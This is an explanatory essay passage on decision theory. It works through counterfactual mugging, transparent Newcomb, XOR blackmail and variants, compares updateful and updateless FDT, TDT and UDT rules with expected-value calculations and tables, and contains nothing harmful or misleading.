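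Nesov adds several conditions that rule out other reasons for paying. The agent learns about the game only after the toss, so she could not have committed herself in advance. She will never meet the predictor again, so she cannot be paying to build a reputation. Nesov also stipulates that the coin would land the same way in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe, where every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. Otherwise she might pay to benefit a real copy of herself who saw heads. If a question omits these conditions, an agent who takes the tails as settled may have an ordinary reason to pay.

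One reader of Nesov's post offered an everyday version of counterfactual mugging. A lottery has two tickets left, at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him. But another reader replied that you have a long relationship with Bob to protect, and a third that the two outcomes aren't linked as they are in the original problem. The story doesn't include the condition that Bob would have handed over a winning ticket only if you would have repaid him for a losing one. The everyday details make paying seem more natural, but they do so by adding reasons to pay that both readings accept.

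A fallible predictor with accuracy *r* pays out on heads with probability *r* if she is disposed to pay and 1 − *r* if she is disposed to refuse.

- Paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × *r* × $10,000 = $5,000*r* − $50.
- Refusing is worth 0.5 × (1 − *r*) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000*r*.

Paying is better when 10,000*r* is more than 5,050, or when accuracy is above 50.5%. At 99%, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50. As in transparent Newcomb, accuracy makes no difference to an agent who treats her observation as settled.

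The updateless answer also depends on the coin's prior probability of heads, even after she has seen how the coin landed. If that probability is *h* and the predictor is perfect, she pays when *h* × $10,000 is more than (1 − *h*) × $100, which is true when *h* is above 1/101 (just under 1%). She would refuse if the coin had a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing heads.

She also needs to know which other games to include. Another reader of Nesov's post imagined a rival predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to all those, and only those, who would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that before meeting either predictor she gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting the original one. Paying is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 33%. (A worked answer under the post gives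 9/29, or about 31%, because it sets the payment at $1,000 instead of $100.) The usual updateless answer assumes that she already knew which game she was in and has since learned only how the coin landed.

### Whether her response affects what she sees

In both problems, an agent must decide whether to give up money after an observation that seems to make the sacrifice pointless. The prediction helps cause that observation in transparent Newcomb but not in counterfactual mugging, where the predictor asks her for $100 half the time, whether she would pay or refuse.

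Dividing each prior value into the part from cases like the one the agent is in and the part from all other cases shows how this affects the calculation. The figures are for a predictor that is 99% accurate in transparent Newcomb and perfect in counterfactual mugging.

| Response | Cases with the observation she has made | Other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full box: take B only | $990,000 | $10 | $990,010 |
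| Full box: take both | $10,010 | $990 | $11,000 |
| Tails: pay | −$50 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Tails: refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nearly all of the one-boxer's expected winnings come from cases in which she sees a full box, as she does now. The payer's expected winnings come entirely from cases in which the coin lands heads, and she only loses money in the cases where she has to decide.

The forum post *Two Types of Updatelessness* draws a related distinction between "all-upside" and "mixed-upside" cases. In an all-upside case, updateless reasoning is better for the agent in the situation she is actually in. In a mixed-upside case, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves she no longer believes are real, and whether the policy is a good bet depends on her prior. Transparent Newcomb doesn't perfectly fit the all-upside description. One-boxers are nearly always rich,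 but an agent who can see the million would still get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

A comment under the post offers a criterion that suits transparent Newcomb better. According to the commenter, the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case, but in counterfactual mugging the agent exists whatever she chooses, while in an all-upside case a different choice can prevent her situation from arising. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, an agent who would take both boxes never sees a full one, whereas in counterfactual mugging an agent who would refuse to pay is asked just as often as anyone else.

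In counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks for the money whenever the coin lands tails, even from people it expects to refuse, so an agent can refuse without making the prediction wrong. People new to the problem sometimes confuse it with transparent Newcomb. One reader told Nesov that if the predictor had really worked out that he would pay, then either he would pay or the situation could not occur. That reasoning would be sound for an agent who sees a full box in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor.

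### When the coin asks for money either way

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma changes counterfactual mugging so that an agent who pays gains in the actual world. The forum post *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* restates the original version, which its author and another forum user devised independently. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and tells the agent the result. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks her for $100, then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

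| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent always pays and gains $9,900 however the coin lands. She would also always pay if she chose her responses to heads and tails separately. Being willing to pay on heads costs her $100 if the coin lands heads and earns her $10,000 if it lands tails, so it adds $4,950 to her average gain whatever she would do on tails. Being willing to pay on tails adds another $4,950. With a predictor of accuracy *r*, always paying is worth $10,000*r* − $100 and never paying is worth $10,000(1 − *r*), so always paying is better when *r* is above 50.5%, the same threshold as before.

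Suppose instead that she sees heads, takes it as settled and treats what she would have done on tails as independent of her choice. She gets the $10,000 only if she would have paid on tails, and either way she is $100 better off if she refuses. She would reason the same way after tails, so she ends up with nothing whichever way the coin lands. This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which her opponent is the version of herself who sees the other coin result. She does best if she refuses and the other self pays, but both do better if both pay than if both refuse.

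The argument for refusing depends on treating the agent's responses to heads and tails as separate. An EDT agent who sees heads may think that she would almost certainly have done the same on tails, because nothing about the coin gives her a reason to act differently. Paying is then strong evidence that she will receive the $10,000, so she pays even though she has fully updated on heads. The problem therefore distinguishes an updateless agent from a CDT agent, but not from every updateful agent. If the predictor asked for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, the agent would have less reason to assume that her two responses match.

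The refined version has a much smaller payment and much larger stakes. The predictor asks for $1, and it does $1,000,000 of damage to the agent if it predicted that she would not have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who always pays loses $1 and one who never pays loses $1,000,000, again whichever way the coin lands. The refined version also specifies the order of events. The predictor tosses the coin, predicts her response to the other result, seals the prediction in an envelope, explains the game, asks for the $1, and opens the envelope once she has decided.

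The order needed spelling out because readers had misunderstood the problem. One read it as a plain threat, in which refusing now causes the damage now. The same reader later argued that someone who refuses could never be harmed, because the punishment depended on a version of him who did not exist. Another replied that the predictor's forecast about that version is a fact in the actual world, and that this forecast leads to the damage. Someone also pointed out that the original version involves a reward and the refined one involves a threat. Some people think one should give in to offers of reward but never to threats, so refusing in the refined version may have nothing to do with updating.

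### The answers side by side

In the table, "give up" means leaving the $1,000 in box A or paying the sum requested, and "keep" means taking the $1,000 or refusing to pay. The predictor is 99% accurate in the first two problems and perfect in the other two. CDT gives the answers in the "observation settled" column for every problem. EDT does too, except that it may pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma.

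| Problem and observation | Value beforehand: give up / keep | Updateless answer | Value with observation settled: give up / keep | Answer with observation settled | Accuracy above which the updateless agent gives up the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, full box | $990,010 / $11,000 | Take B only | $1,000,000 / $1,001,000 | Take both | 50.03% |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | −$10,990 / −$990,000 | Pay | −$1,000 / $0 | Refuse | 50.03% |
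| Counterfactual mugging, tails | $4,950 / $0 | Pay | −$100 / $0 | Refuse | 50.5% |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, heads or tails | $9,900 / $0 | Pay | Giving up is $100 worse if the two responses are separate | Refuse if the responses are separate, pay if they almost certainly match | 50.5% |

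## Is there a single updateful version of FDT?

There is no single updateful version of FDT. An agent who follows FDT and treats her observation as evidence has to update on what she has seen and set the logical node to each of her options in turn. She can do these in either order, and the order can change her answer. Two updateful followers of FDT can therefore disagree about how many boxes to take in transparent Newcomb and about whether to pay a blackmailer.

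### Updating and intervening in either order

A CDT agent gets the same result whether she updates on her observation before or after setting her physical act, because the act cannot change what she has already seen. An FDT agent sets a logical node instead, and what she sees may depend on that node. In transparent Newcomb, the predictor works out her response to a full box before deciding whether to fill it. If she imagines responding differently, she has to decide whether to imagine the box's contents changing too.

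We know of no published comparison of the two orders for FDT. The names, definitions and calculations below are ours unless we credit someone else.

Under the intervene-then-condition rule, the agent does the following for each option:

1. She starts from her prior probabilities.
2. She sets the logical node to the option and recalculates everything that depends on it.
3. She discards the cases in which she would not have seen what she has in fact seen.
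4. She averages the utility over the cases that remain.

In symbols, she maximises E(V | do(N = a), OBS = x), where N is the logical node for the observation *x*.

Under the update-then-intervene rule, she does this:

1. She starts from her prior probabilities and discards the cases that don't fit her observation. This revises her beliefs about everything, including things her response cannot influence, such as whether the predictor has made a mistake.
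2. She sets the logical node to the option and keeps her revised beliefs about whatever does not depend on the node.
3. She recalculates everything that does depend on it, even the observation.
4. She averages the utility over the results.

She may end up valuing an option by imagining that she never saw what is in front of her. People reason this way about ordinary events. Suppose a driver brakes on a bend, feels the car slide and gets home safely. She knows from the slide that the road was icy. When she wonders what would have happened if she hadn't braked, she still imagines the ice but no longer assumes that she got home. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose do-operator FDT borrows, answers such questions in the same order, first updating on the evidence and then changing the action.

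### Seeing a full box

In transparent Newcomb, an agent who follows the intervene-then-condition rule takes both boxes, because the million is there in every case she keeps.

If the predictor never errs, she has no cases from which to value two-boxing. Anyone who writes a question with a perfect predictor needs a convention for this, and the obvious conventions disagree:

- She could ignore any option that would have made her observation impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar convention for EDT, under which an agent does not consider actions that have probability zero. This leaves only one-boxing.
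- She could let the predictor's error rate shrink towards zero and keep the answer she gets along the way, which is two-boxing.
- She could accept that the rule gives no answer.

An agent who follows the update-then-intervene rule can take one box, because resetting the node also resets the contents of box B. With a fallible predictor, her choice depends on how likely she thought she was to one-box.

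To see why, take the model of the predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares use. A background variable makes the predictor accurate 99% of the time and inaccurate 1% of the time, and an inaccurate predictor predicts the opposite of what the agent would do. This variable doesn't depend on her response. Let *p* be the probability she gave, before looking, to taking only box B if it turned out to be full. A full box could come about in two ways:

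- She is a one-boxer and the predictor was right, with probability 0.99*p*.
- She is a two-boxer and the predictor was wrong, with probability 0.01(1 − *p*).

Once she sees the full box, her probability that the predictor was right this time is

*c* = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

She keeps this value of *c* while she sets the node. If she sets it to one-boxing, a correct predictor fills the box and she gets $1,000,000. A mistaken one leaves it empty, and we assume that she then takes both boxes for $1,000. If she sets it to two-boxing, a correct predictor leaves her with $1,000 and a mistaken one gives her $1,001,000. The two options are therefore worth:

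- One-boxing: *c* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *c*) × $1,000
- Two-boxing: *c* × $1,000 + (1 − *c*) × $1,001,000

One-boxing is better if 999*c* > 1,000(1 − *c*), which holds when *c* is above 1,000/1,999, or about 50.03%. Putting in the formula for *c* gives

0.99*p* × 999 > 0.01(1 − *p*) × 1,000

This holds when *p* is above 10/999.01, or about 1.001%. So she takes one box if she thought beforehand that she had more than about a 1% chance of doing so.

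| Prior probability of one-boxing on a full box | Probability that the predictor was right, given a full box | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | $990,010 | $11,000 | Take B only |
| 10% | 91.7% | $916,750 | $84,333 | Take B only |
| 1% | 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 | Take both |
| 0.1% | 9.0% | $91,074 | $910,836 | Take both |

In the first row, seeing the full box gives her no evidence about whether the predictor has erred, so the values are the same as the updateless ones. In the last row, she was nearly sure that she would take both boxes, so the most likely explanation of the full box is that the predictor erred. When she imagines one-boxing, she still believes that the predictor probably erred. But a predictor that errs about a one-boxer leaves the box empty, so one-boxing seems likely to lose her the million.

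The threshold in this model is close to the predictor's error rate, so it would be about 10% for a predictor that is right 90% of the time. It also depends on the kind of mistake the predictor makes. Suppose the predictor reads the agent correctly 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin to choose its prediction, which still makes it 99% accurate. A coin toss that filled the box for a two-boxer would also have filled it for a one-boxer, so an agent who sees a full box can be sure that it would also have been full if she were a one-boxer. One-boxing is then worth exactly $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth less unless the chance that the predictor actually read her is below 0.1%. The threshold for *p* falls from about 1% to about 0.001%, although the usual statement of the problem is unchanged.

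With a perfect predictor, there is no threshold. A full box then means that the predictor was right, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes only box B. The exception is an agent who was certain that she would two-box, since on her beliefs a full box could never have appeared. Update-then-intervene therefore gives a clear answer if the predictor is perfect but needs a value for *p* if it is fallible, whereas intervene-then-condition needs a convention only if the predictor is perfect.

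Yudkowsky and Soares criticise EDT because an agent's choice can depend on how likely she thought she was to make it. A similar criticism applies to the update-then-intervene rule. An agent who follows it will calculate that she should one-box if she expects to one-box, but that she should two-box if she is nearly certain that she will two-box.

### Seeing tails

In counterfactual mugging, the two orders give the same answer because the coin toss does not depend on the agent's response. Changing the node therefore cannot make heads possible again.

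Under intervene-then-condition, she sets the node to paying or refusing and then discards every case in which the coin landed heads. Under update-then-intervene, she first becomes certain of tails and stays certain when she sets the node. Her imagined response still changes the predictor's forecast, but the forecast affects her winnings only on heads. Either way, she compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so she refuses. Neither her prior probability of paying nor the predictor's accuracy makes a difference.

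### Receiving the XOR blackmail letter

The two rules disagree again in XOR blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein. The agent doesn't know whether she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who does know sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay.

She has received the letter, which states this condition, and must decide whether to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. The name comes from "exclusive or", the logical term for "exactly one of these".

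Paying cannot get rid of termites. But anyone who pays on receiving the letter turns out to have none, and anyone who refuses turns out to have them. Suppose that 10% of houses have termites, and take 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse:

| | 1,000 people who would pay | 1,000 people who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| With termites | 100, none of whom gets a letter | 100, all of whom get a letter |
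| Without termites | 900, all of whom get a letter | 900, none of whom gets a letter |
| Average loss among everyone | $100,900 | $100,000 |
| Average loss among those who get a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

An updateless agent compares the averages for everyone and refuses to pay. An agent who follows the intervene-then-condition rule compares the averages for people who get a letter, so she pays. An EDT agent also pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a predictor can reliably extract money from EDT agents by sending them this kind of good news, and the same is true of agents who follow the intervene-then-condition rule. They add that an EDT agent would stop paying only if she assigned zero probability to paying, because then she could not consider it. An agent who follows the intervene-then-condition rule would pay even then, since she can set the node to an option she had ruled out.

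Under update-then-intervene, the agent uses the letter to revise her probability of termites. If she thought she was 90% likely to refuse, the letter raises that probability from 10% to 50%. She then sets the node, but the probability of termites stays at 50% because her response has no influence on them. If she imagines refusing, she expects to lose $500,000. If she imagines paying, she still has a 50% chance of losing the million, and she also loses $1,000 if there are no termites. If there are termites, she keeps the $1,000, because the predictor would have foreseen that she would pay and would not have sent the letter. Paying therefore costs $500,500 on average, so she refuses.

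The same holds for other starting beliefs. If *s* is her probability of termites after reading the letter, refusing saves her $1,000 × (1 − *s*) on average. The options tie only if she was already certain she would refuse, in which case the letter proves to her that she has termites.

### The three rules compared

The predictor is 99% accurate in transparent Newcomb and perfect in the other two problems.

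| Rule | Transparent Newcomb, full box | Counterfactual mugging, tails | XOR blackmail, letter received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless FDT | Take B only | Pay | Refuse |
| Intervene-then-condition | Take both | Refuse | Pay |
| Update-then-intervene | Take B only if her prior probability of doing so was above about 1%, otherwise take both | Refuse | Refuse |

Intervene-then-condition gives the same answers as EDT in all three problems, but the two rules differ elsewhere. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had hit her, so she takes the $1. An agent who sets the logical node ignores this correlation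 and takes the $100. She does so under all three rules, because she makes no observation in this problem.

An agent who follows the update-then-intervene rule usually takes one box in transparent Newcomb but refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. *Two Types of Updatelessness* says it is quite possible to construct a similar theory, one that gets the benefits of updateless reasoning in all-upside cases but not in mixed-upside ones, and gives asymptotic decision theory as an example. The post also describes the reverse combination as unlikely, since any natural theory that pays in counterfactual mugging would probably handle the all-upside cases too.

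But an agent who follows the update-then-intervene rule can disagree with an updateless one when her response affects what she sees. One example is the blackmail program whose author has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. An updateless agent refuses, because refusing costs her $900 on average and paying costs her $1,000. An agent who follows the update-then-intervene rule first uses the letter to update the probability that the blackmailer would have sent it even to a refuser. If she thought beforehand that she was equally likely to pay or refuse, the updated probability is about 0.18%. Refusing would then cost her about $1,800 on average, so she pays.

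She refuses only if she had thought she was more than about 90% likely to pay. If she expects to refuse, the letter is strong evidence that the blackmailer has made a mistake, so she pays to avoid losing a million dollars. If she is nearly certain that she will pay, she expects the letter and has little reason to suspect a mistake, so she refuses. An agent who can foresee her own choice therefore never settles on an answer.

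Yudkowsky and Soares find a similar instability in CDT, in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has correctly predicted which of two cities a traveller will be in tomorrow. A traveller who follows CDT and expects to stay in Damascus wants to flee to Aleppo, but once he expects to flee, he wants to stay. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, and such an instability would also count against update-then-intervene as a general guide to action.

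### The updateful FDT of the 2023 taxonomy

MacDermott and colleagues define updateful FDT with the formula E[U | do(D), Obs], reversing an arrow so that choosing an act also changes the agent's rule. This version takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb. They expect it to disagree with EDT about XOR blackmail, which implies that it refuses to pay, but they give no calculation.

In the usual notation, this formula means intervening first and then conditioning. This order explains the two-boxing, but it also implies paying in XOR blackmail. If choosing to pay changes the agent's rule, it also changes the prediction, and a payer receives a letter only when she has no termites. Read literally, the formula therefore agrees with EDT.

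Update-then-intervene gives the refusal that MacDermott and colleagues expect, but it also leads most agents to one-box in transparent Newcomb. Neither order accounts for both of their answers.

Under a third rule, the agent updates, sets her choice and recalculates what depends on it, while holding fixed whatever she has observed. In transparent Newcomb, a box she sees is full stays full, so she takes both. In XOR blackmail, she has still received the letter and her probability of termites doesn't change, so paying would only cost her $1,000 and she refuses. CDT gives the same answers in these two problems. Unlike a CDT agent, though, she would one-box in ordinary Newcomb and cooperate with an exact copy, because she has not observed the prediction or the copy's choice, so they can change with her own choice. This rule fits everything that MacDermott and colleagues report about updateful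 FDT, so it may be the version they mean.

Their graph does not help much in deciding. Reversing the arrow in transparent Newcomb creates a circle, in which the agent's act affects her rule, her rule affects the prediction, the prediction affects what she sees, and what she sees affects her act. They argue elsewhere that a well-defined problem should not contain such a circle. Setting the act breaks the circle, but an agent who wanted to update first would have to use the graph from before the reversal.

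Holding the observation fixed also creates a problem. With a perfect predictor, the agent has to imagine taking both boxes after the predictor has filled box B, which the problem says cannot happen. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to CDT in XOR blackmail. A CDT agent with termites who refuses to pay believes that she would still have received the letter if she had paid, which would require an infallible predictor to have made a mistake.

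### Timeless decision theory

Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky developed before FDT, is the closest thing in the literature to update-then-intervene. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) summarizes TDT as the rule that an agent should choose as though it controls the output of the abstract computation it implements, in every instance and simulation of that computation.

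The post explains why a model of the world needs a separate variable for that output. Two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are about to compute 123 × 456. Under the standard rules for causal graphs, someone who knows the complete physical state of both machines but hasn't done the sum should treat their displays as independent. Yet if she learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she will expect the same on Venus. Adding a variable for the result, on which both displays depend, resolves this conflict. An agent's decision and a good prediction of it depend on a shared variable in the same way.

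TDT tells the agent to pick the action A that maximises the sum, over all outcomes O, of

Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". The agent sets the output of her computation to A and works out what would follow, given the rest of the universe.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) describes how an agent treats facts she already knows when she imagines a different output. She takes the starting state of her computation as given and draws no new conclusions about its causes, but she recalculates any known fact that depends on the output. This recalculation separates update-then-intervene from rules that hold the observation fixed.

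The post's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, with a payment of $100. Once the agent is in the city, she knows that the driver picked her up. Her rescue depended on a prediction of her decision, so she recalculates whether it would have happened and concludes that the driver would have left her in the desert if she had decided not to pay. She therefore pays, even if she made no promise and did not know at the time that the driver was predicting her. The driver only has to show credibly that the prediction was reasonably accurate and not a pure guess. Yudkowsky doesn't derive a threshold, but with the figures used earlier for the hitchhiker, the update-then-intervene rule has her pay if her prior probability of paying was above about 1%, the same threshold as in transparent Newcomb.

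Yudkowsky contrasts this with the updateless theory of Nesov and Dai, which he calls "even stranger". As he understands it, an updateless agent ignores every fact except which inputs her computation has received. She gives each possible universe a weight that she never revises, including universes she would ordinarily consider logically impossible, such as one where the third decimal digit of pi is 3.

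On this account, a TDT agent should refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The coin toss does not depend on her output, so it belongs to "the rest of the universe", and she has seen it land tails. MIRI's later remark that TDT "made the mistake of conditioning on observations" fits this reading. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also fits it, since it comments that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of TDT's open problems. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where Dai set out the updateless alternative, uses counterfactual mugging as its first example.

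Not everyone accepted that TDT refuses to pay. In the forum thread *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, someone who had read in an old article that it refuses wondered why people did not treat this as a decisive argument for updateless decision theory. One commenter replied that TDT is underspecified, and that Nesov claimed one could set it up by hand to pay, while others were sceptical. Another thought that most people did regard the problem as a good argument for the updateless theory, but wanted a formal statement of where the two theories agree. A third argued that a disposition to pay has an expected value of $4,950 to the agent's past self, and that it would be strange if the passage of time stopped a "timeless" agent from acting on it.

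*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), the fullest exposition of TDT, gives some support to the charge that the theory is underspecified. It describes the procedure informally and applies it to ordinary Newcomb, where the agent has no relevant observation to update on. Yudkowsky postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add further steps related to ratifiability, the idea that a choice should still look best once the agent expects to make it. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2023) gives a shorter account of TDT, which MIRI recommended as the more precise of the two.

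The dispute over the 2009 formula is about what "rest of universe" includes. If it includes the result of the coin toss, the agent refuses to pay. To make her pay, whoever sets up the problem would have to leave that result out, so that heads was still possible in her calculation. But then she would be valuing her options with the probabilities she held before she saw the coin, as an updateless agent does.

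## Do updateless theories agree with one another?

Updateless theories agree about the standard versions of transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging, but they can disagree about other problems. An updateless agent still has to settle whether her options are single actions or whole policies, how far back her prior should go, and whether working something out counts as observing it.

### Choosing one room at a time

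Wei Dai proposed UDT 1.0 in August 2009 and UDT 1.1 in February 2010. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states both as formulas. A UDT 1.0 agent who receives the input X calculates, for each output Y she could give,

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would come about if she responded to X with Y. She gives the output with the highest value. A UDT 1.1 agent sets the input aside at first. For each policy *f*, she calculates

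EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Once she has found the best policy, she looks up what it prescribes for X. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* now defines the theory in this second way.

Dai had expected the two calculations to agree. In a comment under *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024), Dai quotes the original explanation that choosing the best output for each input was supposed to produce the best overall strategy, because the agent accounts for logical correlations between instances of herself. Dai then found an apparent counterexample, which appears again in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* (2019). In it, a predictor copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy picks option A or B without consulting the other, and each gets $10 if they pick differently.

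The same difficulty arises without any copying. An agent wakes in a room that is equally likely to be red or blue, and she must press button A or button B. A perfect predictor works out which button she would have pressed if the room had been the other colour. She gets $100 if that button differs from the one she presses.

| In the red room | In the blue room | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
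| A | B | $100 |
| B | A | $100 |
| B | B | $0 |

A UDT 1.1 agent compares these four policies and picks one of the two that pay. She breaks the tie between them before she takes the colour into account, so she would break it the same way in either room.

A UDT 1.0 agent who wakes in the red room compares only A and B, and their value depends on what she would do in the blue room. If she gives probability *b* to pressing A there, then pressing A in the red room is worth $100 × (1 − *b*) and pressing B is worth $100 × *b*. At *b* = 50% the two are equal, and if she settles ties by pressing the first button, she presses A in both rooms and gets nothing. A different guess may also get her nothing. If she puts *b* at 60%, she presses B in the red room, but if in the blue room she would make the same guess about the red room, she presses B there as well.

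She does no better if she is certain that her two answers match. She then expects to press the same button in both rooms, which is worth nothing whichever button it is. An agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy gains from believing that their choices match, but here she needs to press different buttons in the two rooms.

One can defend UDT 1.0 on the grounds that it doesn't specify where the probabilities M come from. A programmer could build an agent who is sure in the red room that A wins and sure in the blue room that B wins. The agent would then collect the $100 while still following UDT 1.0. Critics call this cheating, since the programmer has chosen the policy in advance and hidden it in the agent's beliefs. Both sides have a point, because UDT 1.0 allows the right answer but its formula doesn't by itself produce it.

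*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* compares the agent's possible selves to players in a game who all want the same thing. Such players can still get stuck in an arrangement that none of them can improve alone. Suppose the agent gets $100 for pressing A in both rooms, $200 for pressing B in both, and nothing if the buttons differ. If she chooses room by room and thinks she is more than two-thirds likely to press A in the other room, she presses A. If she chooses a policy for both rooms at once, she presses B in both.

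The critic who disputed Yudkowsky and Soares's footnotes about policies used a case with one agent and a predictor. The agent will learn whether some statement is true and then choose 0 or 1. The predictor doesn't know whether the statement is true, but it reads her source code and estimates her probability of choosing 1 if the statement is false (*p*₀) and if it is true (*p*₁). Her utility is

*p*₀ − 100(*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

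Choosing 1 in both cases is worth 1, and choosing 0 in both is worth 0. If she chooses 1 in only one case, she gets −99 or −100. An agent who expects to choose 0 in one case therefore does best to choose 0 in the other, and so misses the better policy of choosing 1 in both. The footnotes would be right if they made the narrower claim that policies matter only when an agent's possible selves must coordinate before any of them has seen anything.

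### A guard, an inmate and a copy

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* brings a similar charge against FDT as printed. Someone copies an agent, and the two play a prisoner's dilemma in which chance makes one of them the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns her own role, and they cannot communicate. The guard's payoffs are slightly better:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
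|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

In the printed equation, the guard intervenes on the logical node for "guard". The inmate acts on a different node, which does not depend on the guard's. The guard therefore takes the inmate's act as given, and she gains 2 by defecting if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons in the same way, so both defect and get 0 and −1, when they could have had 4 and 3 by cooperating. An agent who knew this game was coming would want to become someone who cooperates in either role, so FDT would recommend that she stop following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares treat that kind of recommendation as a serious objection to CDT.

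According to the post, it would not help if both nodes depended on a shared computation further upstream, because an agent who sets a node directly cuts it off from everything upstream. A commenter then pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy. In that version, the agent can compare cooperating in both roles with the other three policies, and she cooperates. The post now has a note limiting its argument to the printed formula.

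But the argument against the printed formula leaves out half of the guard's prior. Before chance assigned the roles, she was just as likely to become the inmate, and an updateless agent still counts that possibility. Her copy would then be the guard and would act on the same "guard" node. With both possibilities included, the four policies have these values:

| As guard | As inmate | Calculation | Expected utility |
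|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 5 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) | −0.5 |

Cooperating as guard is better by 3 if she would cooperate as inmate and by 1 if she would defect as inmate. The same holds with the roles swapped. So an agent who applies the printed formula with a prior from before the roles were known cooperates, even though she chooses one action at a time.

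The guard defects if her prior already includes her role, because she then counts only the guard's payoff. She would still defect if she chose a policy instead of an action. Her favourite policy is to defect as guard and cooperate as inmate, which is worth 6 to her. The inmate's favourite is the reverse, which is worth 5 to the inmate. Each follows the part of her favourite policy that applies to her own role, so both defect. The answer in this game therefore depends on when the prior dates from, and not on whether the agent chooses an action or a policy.

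With slightly different payoffs, the original charge is correct. If mutual defection gives the inmate 1 and the guard 2, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but defecting in both roles is now worth 1.5 on average, while defecting in only one is still worth 0.5. An agent who chooses role by role will defect if she thinks she is less than 25% likely to cooperate in the other role, whereas one who chooses a policy cooperates in both roles and averages 3.5.

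### How long to think before choosing

Comparing whole policies can take an enormous amount of calculation. Suppose an agent has two possible actions at each step and sees one of two things after each. Over five steps, she could face 31 different decision points, so she has 2³¹ policies to compare, or about two billion. Over ten steps, she has about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* adds that she would need to know from the start how the world would respond to every policy, and UDT 1.1 doesn't explain where she would get that information.

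Thinking time can also affect the outcome directly. Dai describes two updateless agents who play a prisoner's dilemma once. The first must answer within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, and the second has vastly more time. While working out the consequences of its options, the second agent is likely to simulate the first and discover its answer. It then treats that answer as a fact and defects.

Dai's remedy is for the first agent to turn itself into a new program that cooperates if and only if both agents become that program before a deadline. If the second agent discovers this by simulation, its best option is to do the same. In UDT 2, which Dai sketched in 2011, an agent therefore chooses which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. Dai thought two numbered copies could also win their $10 each this way, by both becoming a program that returns A for input 1 and B otherwise.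 Dai reposted the idea in 2019 but was no longer very happy with it.

One of Dai's variants of Newcomb's problem shows why the length of deliberation matters even for a single agent. A predictor simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the box only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The agent can deliberate for up to 10²⁰⁰ steps, with no direct penalty for using them. If she uses them all, she finds the box empty whatever she decides.

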